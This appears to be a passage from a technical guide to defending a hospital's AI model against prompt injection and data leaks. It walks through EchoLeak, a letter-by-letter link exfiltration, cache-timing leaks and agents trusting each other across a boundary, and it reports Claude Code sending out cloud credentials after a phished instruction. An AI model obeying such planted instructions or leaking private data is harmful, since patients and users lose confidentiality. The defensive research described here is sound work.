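### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An answer that seems to reach only Dr Osei's screen can reach other people too, as EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, showed. The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw and published the details in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw was reported to Microsoft in January 2025 and the fix was finished in May.

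An attacker only had to send the victim an email containing planted instructions. These could make Copilot fetch private data and put it into a web address in its answer, which carried the data to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral note in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded both a Microsoft classifier for planted instructions and a filter on links. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

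The permitted-flow rule covers this case if the software applies it to answers as well as tool calls. An answer based on the email and the victim's files has the label (U, {victim}). If displaying the answer contacts an outside server run by the attacker, the attacker is a recipient but isn't among the permitted readers. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but they also explain how to check them.

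Emails sent only to the user can have the same problem. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. When the user opened one of these emails, its images contacted outside servers, so an attacker could obtain download links to the user's files. The second row of the hospital's table is therefore safe only if the hospital's mail program doesn't load outside images.

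### Planning without reading untrusted text

Labels alone make an ordinary agent much less useful, because most of its actions are blocked once it reads any untrusted text. Willison's Dual LLM pattern, from 2023, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A privileged model that sees only trusted instructions plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

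CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before anything untrusted arrives. If Dr Osei asks the assistant to find an appointment date in an email and send it to the ward secretary, the program might be:

```
email = read_latest_email("family doctor")
date = quarantined_model("Find the appointment date", email)
send_email("ward secretary", date)
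```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each tool call. A planted instruction can't add a call or change the recipient, because the program already fixes both. The instruction can still corrupt `date`, so the secretary might receive a false date or some other text.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, with and without its policy checks.

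| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The completion rates are rough because they come from three runs of only 16 tasks. Still, fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all attacks by itself. Adding the policy checks stopped the last few but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. In about two-thirds of the benchmark's task-attack pairs, the attack needs a call that the plan would never contain. The protection failed when the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, because the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested.

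Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, loses less task performance. Its planner can mark particular untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, which is called endorsement, but only before it reads any real outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with its checks always on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to pay whatever bill the file describes.

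Planning ahead is hardest when each step depends on what the last one revealed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plan had to cover every likely screen, and it contained about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. Frontier models kept at most 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could also steer the agent into an unwanted branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent could click the advertisement while still following the plan.

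### Variables that hide text until the planner needs it

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, chooses one action at a time and hides less. It puts part of a tool result into a variable only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. The planner might see an email's date, for example, but only a variable name in place of the body. It then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
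- It can have an isolated model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into another variable.
- It can inspect the variable, which adds the variable's label to the context and may block later calls.

The second and third options work well together if the answer has a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this email ask for an appointment?" carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planner inspect that answer and still act, but this exception does not extend to free-text answers.

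Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

| Environment | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against either agent with checks. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting a poisoned variable and then continuing. Protection lowered the average completion rate across the four environments from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES and 42% for the plain agent with checks.

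Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty handling variables. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Other tasks failed by design, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

### Two agents with different credentials

Prompt Flow Integrity, from Kim and colleagues, gives its trusted and untrusted agents different access tokens. The trusted agent has the user's full permissions and receives untrusted data only as identifiers, such as `#DATA0`. The untrusted agent reads the raw text and has a restricted token, which might allow a public web search but no access to private files. It can therefore use some tools itself, unlike CaMeL's quarantined model.

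The system alerts the user before untrusted data enters a privileged call or the final answer, and before the trusted agent treats that data as instructions. Each alert shows the data, its source and its destination. Because the alerts cover final answers, an EchoLeak-style answer built from untrusted text would at least have caused one.

In the April 2025 version, no attack succeeded on any AgentDojo task with any of four models. Without the system, attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks for GPT-4o, 64% for GPT-4o-mini, 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the system, the share of tasks that the agent completed without a successful attack rose from 28% to 56% across these models, but responses took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that models process.

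In their figure of zero, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever an alert appeared, on the assumption that the user might refuse. The agent raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 if it had asked about every tool call. Fewer alerts give users more reason to read them, but some users will still approve an attack.

### Planning for fewer approvals

A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that approval prompts may often fail to stop dangerous commands. According to Willison, the testers put one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid participants, and only 13.6% refused it. Fewer, more informative prompts might work better, which is a reason to design agents that rarely need to ask for approval.

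Kolluri and colleagues built such an agent, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. They measure the share of n tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / n

They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based systems because those systems could not ask for approval, while the unprotected agent acted freely. In practice, a company would make the unprotected agent ask before each consequential call. The table shows results for k = 0 on AgentDojo with o3-mini.

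| Agent | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before consequential calls | 24.3% |
| Plain agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

FIDES's planner isn't given the policies and may inspect a variable needlessly, which then blocks its next call. PRUDENTIA's planner is given each tool's policy and the label of its own context, and it must justify inspecting a variable first. With o4-mini, this roughly halved the approvals needed on completed tasks, from 36.8 to 19.2 across the benchmark, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%).

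PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving calls. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves the most effort but carries the most risk, because the endorsement covers the whole email, including any instruction the user overlooks. The experiments assumed that people would recognise attacks, so they don't show how often people would miss them. The hospital could reasonably let Dr Osei endorse a short note from a known colleague but not a long forwarded thread.

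### Labelling the sources

All these systems depend on someone labelling the data correctly. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A hospital has no such list of attacks to work from. It could treat everything as untrusted by default, as Prompt Flow Integrity does, but the assistant would then constantly need approval.

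The patient record in the example is simpler than real ones, which contain referral letters from outside the hospital and forms that patients have filled in. Labelling a whole real record T would let an attacker's text pass as trusted, so the hospital would need to label individual fields, such as T for laboratory results and U for scanned letters.

Software can also lose a correct label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but included a summary of them in its request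 to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the request and followed a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

The remedy was to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and 0.0% once the separate channels were added. Adding the channels made little difference on this benchmark, but the demonstration shows that an attacker who targets the boundary between individually protected agents can get through.

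### Labels that spread

A context's label can only become stricter as the agent reads more. Eventually the agent may be able to do very little, a problem that security researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it without any language model. They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents, made some calls introduce a secret label and measured:

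loss = (calls that introduce a secret label or run under one) / (all calls)

The loss measures how many calls a policy might block, not how many tasks would fail. Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly. When messages passed through a central coordinator, the coordinator picked up the labels and passed them on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, using a coordinator raised the loss by about 5 percentage points over direct contact.

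Using more agents reduced the loss because each had its own context, but it also created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss in every layout. For the hospital, this suggests using one agent for patient records and another for outside mail.

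No layout eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to relax labels. The hospital could begin each request with a fresh context, so that reading a supplier's email in the morning doesn't block refunds in the afternoon. It could also approve a few fixed conversions, such as a small program that accepts a value from an outside email only if it is a valid date, then marks it as trusted enough to put in the calendar. An attacker could still supply a wrong date but couldn't pass an instruction through the program.

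### Information in the agent's choices

Labels on data don't cover everything an outsider can learn. Suppose the assistant reads a patient's record and then sends the hospital's public leaflet on epilepsy to the patient's employer. The leaflet is stored in a variable with its own public label, so the permitted-flow rule allows the message. The employer can still guess the diagnosis, because the assistant's choice of leaflet depended on the record. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such indirect flows. They consider full prevention too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads something secret.

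*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal counterexample, in which an agent with correct labels on its data leaks a secret through a branch in its plan. CaMeL has a strict mode for this problem, which also labels whatever happens inside a branch that depends on a secret. But Garby and colleagues point out that it misses branches the program doesn't take. With a diagnosis in place of their bank balance, a program of this kind would be:

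```
flag = True
leak = True
if diagnosis == "epilepsy":
    flag = False
if flag:
    leak = False
if leak:
    send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

If the patient has epilepsy, `flag` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that would change `leak`, so `leak` stays true with its public label and the email goes out. If the patient doesn't have epilepsy, `leak` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider learns the diagnosis from whether "hello" arrives.

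This is a gap in the guarantee, but it is not easy to exploit because an attacker can't normally write the planner's program. Garby and colleagues closed it by designing a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that its labels cover such cases. Their guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

Leaks through choices have also occurred in a real product. Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned or that appeared on pages it had already opened. This rule was meant to stop attackers from getting Claude to put private data in an address. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had bypassed it with a site that led Claude to spell out private facts through the links it followed. Choosing among 26 links, one for each letter, reveals one letter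 per visit (about 4.7 bits), so a ten-letter name takes ten page visits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

No single address contained anything private, so a filter that searched addresses for private text would have found nothing. The permitted-flow rule would have blocked the requests if the software had given each address the label of the whole context, because the site's owner was not allowed to read the user's private data. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by preventing Claude from following links on the pages it opens.

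## Isolating code, sessions and network access

The controls on tool calls depend on knowing what each tool does. An enforcement point can limit a refund because the call includes the invoice and the amount. Suppose the hospital adds a tool called `run_code`, which runs any program the assistant writes. A clerk uploads a spreadsheet of last year's refunds and asks for a monthly chart, and the assistant writes 30 lines of Python to draw it. The policy engine receives this as a call to a permitted tool with one long text argument. No checker can predict what every possible program will do, so rules about that text will catch only the obvious dangers.

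The rights that the operating system gives a running program, or process, determine which files it can read, which credentials it can use and which servers it can contact. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. One agent's start-up file contained 12 keys for other services, and on another agent's machine, any program could read the file that held all of that agent's credentials. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a policy enforced only at tool calls can leave gaps, and they argue for fixed checks at several layers, including the operating system and the network.

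A sandbox restricts the process before the program starts, so the hospital doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important thing they can share is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or use the network. If programs share a kernel, a single flaw in it can let a program escape its sandbox.

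The lightest sandboxes use the host's own kernel to block access to anything not on an approved list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this approach in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The limits also apply to any programs that a command starts, which a check on the command alone would miss.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This kernel handles most requests itself but passes some to the host, so *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than that of a small virtual machine, or microVM. A microVM has its own complete kernel and shares only the hardware and the host software that runs virtual machines.

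| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Reported speed and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel, permitted files | Design goal: starts in under 10 ms, near-normal speed |
| Container | Kernel | Near-normal speed, with most of the overhead in reading and writing data |
| gVisor | Hardware, and the kernel for some requests | 2–5 ms more per new connection, 20–40% more for sequential file reads |
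| Firecracker microVM | Hardware, virtual machine software | Starts in under 125 ms, under 5 MB of extra memory |

These figures come from different machines, so small differences mean little. The top row gives the goals of *Sandlock* (2026), a tool for confining agents' code. The container results come from earlier studies cited in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026), and the gVisor figures come from Maiti. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the microVM, which AWS has used since 2018 to run customers' programs. One host can start up to 150 microVMs per second.

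All of these delays are small compared with the model's own, which Maiti puts at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds per call. If an agent runs 20 programs, each in a new microVM, starting them takes at most 2.5 seconds, while 20 model calls take 10 to 60 seconds. *Sandlock* argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a Python program that finishes in 50 milliseconds. The overhead matters to a service that runs millions of such programs, but a clerk waiting for a chart wouldn't notice it.

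Loading a program's libraries and data can take much longer than starting its sandbox. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that learns which libraries and data agents' programs tend to use and keeps snapshots of sandboxes that already have them in memory. On 15,000 scripts, this reduced both start-up time and total time.

Strong isolation can also interfere with ordinary work. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for programming agents on Apple computers. Docker's product and the paper's own system each passed 19 of 23 tests of everyday capabilities, while the other three each passed 12. Users who can't get their work done in a sandbox are likely to turn it off.

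Anthropic warns that if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, the tool by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Administrators can change a setting to make the tool stop instead. The hospital should do so, because a clerk can't judge such a warning.

### Limiting outbound connections

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic argues that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any sensitive file it can read, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

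The usual network control is an allowlist, a list of sites that the sandbox may contact, enforced by a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, gives each job a Firecracker microVM without a network card, so the proxy is its only route to the network. A connection goes through these steps:

1. The program asks the proxy for a site by name.
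2. If the site is not on the allowlist, the request waits up to two minutes for a person outside the sandbox to approve it.
3. The proxy looks up the site's address and refuses any address on a private network, even if the name is on the allowlist.
4. The proxy opens the connection and records it.

Step 3 would stop the hospital's charting program from reaching the patient database. Ghosh also limits each sandbox to 16 waiting requests, so a program can't overwhelm the approver.

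An allowlist controls which sites the program contacts but not what it sends them. Suppose the hospital permits a code-sharing site because many programs download components from it. The site also accepts uploads, and an attacker can have an account there. A program that follows a planted instruction could upload the clerk's spreadsheet to the attacker's account. Some permitted sites also fetch material from elsewhere on request, and Ghosh warns that these can pass data on.

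More detailed rules help, such as allowing downloads from certain pages and refusing uploads, but a proxy has to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart. On an ordinary encrypted connection, Ghosh's proxy can read only the site's name and the port number. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar idea for agents that operate a browser. Rules about clicks and keystrokes would mean little, so a system called ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests those actions produce.

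Even with a rule against uploads, small amounts of data can leak out, because web addresses can carry data, as in EchoLeak. For the clerk's chart, the hospital can avoid the problem by installing the charting library in advance and giving the sandbox no network access. Programs that need other components could get them from copies on the hospital's own server.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

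Some programs need a credential to use a service. A program that can read the credential can also copy it, and anyone who obtains the copy can use it until somebody cancels the credential. InfoQ (2026) reports a test in which an employee, deceived by a phishing message, told Claude Code to fetch the company's cloud credentials and send them outside the company. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from a genuine user, so asking that user for approval would have been little help.

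A credential broker avoids this by keeping the key outside the sandbox. In Ghosh's version, an administrator ties each key to particular sites and to one field of the request. If the charting program needed refund data from the billing system, it would get the data as follows:

1. The sandbox receives a placeholder, a random string that no service accepts.
2. The program puts the placeholder where the key would normally go and sends its request through the proxy.
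3. If the request is for the billing system and the placeholder is in the right field, the proxy replaces it with the key. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt.
4. The proxy removes any copy of the key from the response before passing it to the program.

Maiti's company uses a simpler broker. A helper container next to each agent holds the keys, and the agent sends its requests there. The helper also limits the rate, size and destination of these requests. Claude Code's web version has a similar proxy for git, the program developers use to exchange code.

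Both designs are sound in principle, but the evidence for them is limited. Ghosh's system, a first version, passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks. One check confirmed that a key reached its own site, and another that the proxy blocked a key placed in the wrong field. The checks show that the parts work, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker. Maiti describes a real deployment but no controlled test.

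A broker keeps the program from stealing the key, but the program can still use the key through the broker for as long as the sandbox runs. If the billing key can issue refunds, so can the program. Like any other credential, the key should therefore have only the permissions the task needs. A program that charts refunds needs only permission to read them.

### A fresh environment for each session

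A reused sandbox can also leak data from one user to the next. If a physician's program saves a list of patients in a temporary folder and the hospital then gives the same sandbox to a clerk, the clerk's program can read the list without breaking any rule. An attacker's program could also leave something behind for later users. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends a short-lived sandbox for each session. Start-up takes around a tenth of a second, so this adds little delay.

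Data that the assistant stores outside the sandbox remains after the sandbox is deleted. Many assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, and *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists such memory as a threat because it can expose sensitive information in later tasks. At the hospital, the software needs a separate memory for each combination of user and role. If each user had just one memory, the assistant could bring up a diagnosis from the previous day's clinical work when a physician signs in only for billing.

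Some systems also save answers and reuse them when somebody asks a similar question. If a physician asks why a patient had two scans and a clerk later asks the same thing, the software could return the physician's answer without running a new search or checking the clerk's access. A saved answer therefore needs the same restrictions as a summary. The simplest safe arrangement is to keep a separate store of answers for each role and leave out answers about individual patients.

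### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Companies that run models also keep a prompt cache, which can leak information without returning any text. The cache stores the intermediate results that a model computes for each token as it reads a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the company can reuse those results, and the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one customer can infer from a fast response that another has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

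Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account and prompts with the same first 95% from another. They then compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

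An attacker had to guess the text before checking whether someone had sent it. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts piece by piece, but they expect reconstruction to be easier with standard forms in which only a few personal details vary. Hospitals use many such forms. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three attacks that did reconstruct prompts, although Gu and colleagues doubted that the simulated attacks they had reviewed would work in practice.

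The leak arises because the cache looks up entries by their text alone. *Governing the KV Cache* adds the user's authenticated identity to the lookup, so one user's prompt never matches another's entry. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that commercial providers now separate caches by organisation, workspace or account. But if the supplier of the hospital's assistant serves all 40 of its hospitals through one account, the hospitals still share a cache, because the provider can't tell them apart. Sun and Xiao also found that disguising the fast responses doesn't close the leak, because the time saved affects other requests too. They recommend a separate cache key for each group that must not learn about the others. The supplier would have to pass these keys to the provider, since only the supplier knows which hospital sent a request.

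Giving each user a separate cache makes some requests slower and more expensive. *Mirage* (2026) notes that users then can't benefit from the beginnings their requests share, and every request to the hospital's assistant begins with the same instructions and list of tools. Some providers keep cache entries for only about five minutes. With that limit, a clerk who asks a question every ten minutes would never benefit from a private cache, while a cache shared by 300 clerks would nearly always contain the instructions.

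The hospital could reasonably share the cache for those fixed instructions, which contain no patient information, and separate everything after them. Gu and colleagues expect a smaller loss because different users' prompts rarely start with the same long text, but that assumption doesn't fit an assistant with long standard instructions.

### IsolateGPT's separate applications

Isolation can also separate applications that work for the same user. Assistants often load several outside applications into one context, where the text of one can influence how the model uses another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two invented taxi applications. The text of one included an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's fares, and the model followed it.

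IsolateGPT runs each application in its own process, with its own model instance and memory. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request, plans which applications it needs and gives each one only the data for its part. Applications can't contact each other directly. If the email application needs a file from the storage application, the exchange works like this:

1. The email application asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file, and the hub replies with the required format.
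2. The email application sends a request in that format.
3. The hub compares the request with its own plan, which it made before any application ran. It then asks the user for permission and adds a warning if the request was not in the plan.
4. The storage application does the work and returns the result through the hub, again with the user's permission.

Ordinary code carries the messages, so planted text can't change what it delivers. The taxi application's instruction had no effect in IsolateGPT because the competitor's fare was never in that application's context.

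Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one application tried to control another or steal data. On a comparable system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, always with a warning. Those that did still succeed if the user clicks "allow", which people often do.

IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as accurately as the shared system, but took longer.

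| Task | Shared system | IsolateGPT | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One application | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several applications | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several applications exchanging data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

IsolateGPT added under 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of the queries. Most of the added time went into planning, which the hub and each application do separately. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The test software granted every permission automatically, so the table leaves out the time a person would spend reading the requests. The measured times do include starting every application from scratch each time, which a system in regular use could avoid.

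The hospital has only a few tools and chose them all itself, so it faces less risk from malicious applications. The design would be more useful to an organisation whose staff can install applications from outside developers.

### AgentSandbox's short-lived agents

AgentSandbox, by contrast, separates tasks. The design, described in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), divides the assistant into a persistent agent, which stores the user's details and preferences, and short-lived agents, which interact with outside services. When Dr Osei asks for a flight to a conference, the persistent agent passes the request to a data minimizer, which selects the facts the task needs, such as the name, dates and city. A new agent receives only those facts, searches for flights and then shuts down. The system checks everything this agent exchanges with outside services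 against fixed rules, and another filter checks its answer before the persistent agent receives it.

If a flight site's reply contains an instruction to send Dr Osei's home address, the short-lived agent can't obey because it never received the address. The instruction is also lost when that agent shuts down, unless it passes the filter and enters the persistent agent's memory.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 44.4% to 4.3% and the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 83.8% to 82.0%. Completion fell from 77.5% to 70.0% on office tasks but rose from 75.0% to 80.0% on travel tasks. These differences may be due to chance because each group had so few tasks. A simpler defence, which removed tools that the task didn't seem to need, let 8.9% of attacks succeed and completed only 71.2% of tasks. The main results don't include running times, but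 using a new agent and several filters for each task probably adds a noticeable delay.

These results come from one style of planted message, and an attacker who studied the system might do better. The data minimizer is also less dependable than a process boundary. It follows written instructions that the system revises based on how earlier tasks went, so it can misjudge what a task needs. Like other model checks, it should only narrow what ordinary permissions allow.

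### What a contained agent can still do

The clerk's assistant can still refund the wrong invoice even if it runs in a perfect microVM with no keys inside and a connection only to the billing system, because the broker adds the key to incorrect requests as well as correct ones. IsolateGPT has the same limit, since Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay inside a single application. A malicious email can therefore still cause the email application to misuse its own functions.

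Files that leave the sandbox can also do harm. Some of the files a coding agent returns may control what other computers run next. Ghosh's system therefore checks each changed file before saving it outside the sandbox and requires explicit consent for files that control automation. For the refund chart, the hospital could accept only an image, which is safer to open than a spreadsheet or a program.

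Code can also bypass the rules for named tools. If the refund tool holds every refund above $200 for a supervisor's approval, but a program in the sandbox can reach the billing system through the broker with a key that allows refunds, the program can issue a $2,000 refund without approval. The hospital has to send such requests through the same enforcement point as the assistant's tool calls, or give the sandbox a key that can't issue refunds.

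## What logs copy and who may read them

Suppose Dr Osei asks the assistant whether a patient's last two scans agree. Physicians are permitted to read patient records, so every access control allows the request. While the assistant answers, its software may also copy the record's text to several other places.

| Copy | What it contains | Who can probably read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt log | The question and everything else in the context | The assistant's developers |
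| Tool-result log | The record as the tool returned it | The team that runs the record tool |
| Trace store | The same text again, linked call by call | Any engineer on duty |
| Error report | The request that failed, often with its arguments | Developers and an error-tracking company |
| Outside vendors' systems | Whatever the hospital sends them | The vendors' staff |

The hospital's policy lets no engineer open a patient record, but an engineer who investigates a slow answer can read one in the trace. In effect, a record d has as readers everyone who can read any copy of it:

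effective readers(d) = ⋃ readers(c), taken over every store c that holds a copy of d

An extra copy of a record can add readers but never remove any. A single trace can hold several copies, because the software resends the whole context to the model at every step. If a tool returns the record after the first of six model calls, the record is in the input of the other five calls as well as in the tool's own result, so the trace can hold six copies.

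### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. A trace in its format consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for each kind of span and marks those that a developer has to switch on.

| Span | Ordinary fields | Opt-in fields |
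|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model, provider, token counts, reason for stopping, type of error | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |
| Document search | Collection searched, number of results requested | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

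For Dr Osei's question, the tool arguments contain the patient's number, the tool result contains the record, and the input messages contain both. The field for retrieved documents can reveal much less because it needs only an identifier and a relevance score for each document.

OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* uses a question about the weather in Paris to show what content capture adds to a trace. With capture off, the trace shows that the model called `get_weather` and that the second call to the model had 97 input tokens. With capture on, the span for that second call also contains the question, the city and the tool's reply.

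Under the conventions, tools should leave content out by default but offer a way to include it, because content is often large and sensitive. Recording it can raise storage costs and conflict with regulations, and an organisation may want different access rules for operational data and user data.

### Versions and defaults

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), the project's website showed version 1.41.0 in May 2026. In June the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that this repository still listed them as "Development" and had no official release by 21 August.

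OpenTelemetry's unfinished standard makes sensitive text harder to locate. OpenTelemetry's guidance is for tools built for version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep their old format unless the user chooses the new one. Robbins and Molkova (2025) described a setting that put message content in events, separate from the spans, but the newer conventions also allow content on the spans themselves. A hospital that restricts access only to the events could leave the same text open in the spans. After each upgrade, it can check by asking the assistant about an invented patient with an unusual name and then searching every log store for that name.

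Defaults differ too, even within one company's products. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says its plugins for coding agents send only metadata, such as the model, token counts, tool names and timing. But according to its documentation, its AI monitoring software captures system prompts and messages unchanged, and the company advises customers to consider filtering sensitive prompts before export.

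Copilot in Visual Studio Code leaves prompts and tool arguments out of its telemetry unless the user turns on a setting, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. The guide tells readers to turn the setting on, and its command for starting a telemetry viewer also turns off the viewer's sign-in. Both choices make sense for a developer working alone on one machine, but a team that copied them to a shared server would expose its prompts to everyone who could reach that server.

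### Debugging without content

If the hospital records no content, its engineers can still see which step made an answer take 45 seconds, how many tokens it used and whether a tool failed. They can't tell why the assistant refunded the wrong invoice, because the trace doesn't contain the invoice number. By default, the hospital could record only a few arguments that engineers often need, such as the invoice number and the amount.

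Turning off content capture doesn't remove all sensitive information. If a tool is called `read_hiv_clinic_record`, somebody who knows the clinic's schedule may be able to identify a patient from the tool's name and the time of the call. The setting also doesn't affect logs that other software writes. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a study by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, one test application wrote an error message that repeated whatever a visitor had typed as a username. If the hospital's record tool puts the failed request in its error messages, patients' names will reach the error reports whether content capture is on or off.

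### Redaction and pseudonyms

Redaction software looks for names, numbers and other identifiers and removes them before the text goes to the log store. Card numbers and access keys have regular formats, so the software can find most of them by matching patterns. Names are harder to find because "Rose" and "May" are also ordinary words. Some text identifies a patient without naming them, such as "the mayor's broken hip".

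Even a low error rate leaves identifiers in many traces. If the software finds 99% of identifiers, its errors are independent, and each trace contains 40 identifiers, about 330 of every 1,000 traces would still contain at least one. The hospital can estimate the error rate for its own letters by running the software on text about invented patients. Redaction can reduce what a leak would reveal, but it isn't a good reason to give more people access to the traces.

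Redaction also makes some faults harder to find. If the software replaces every name with "[NAME]", an engineer can't tell whether the assistant confused two patients. A pseudonym that stays the same for each patient keeps that information. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest keyed hashes for the fixed identifiers in an agent's records, and the hospital could use them for patient numbers:

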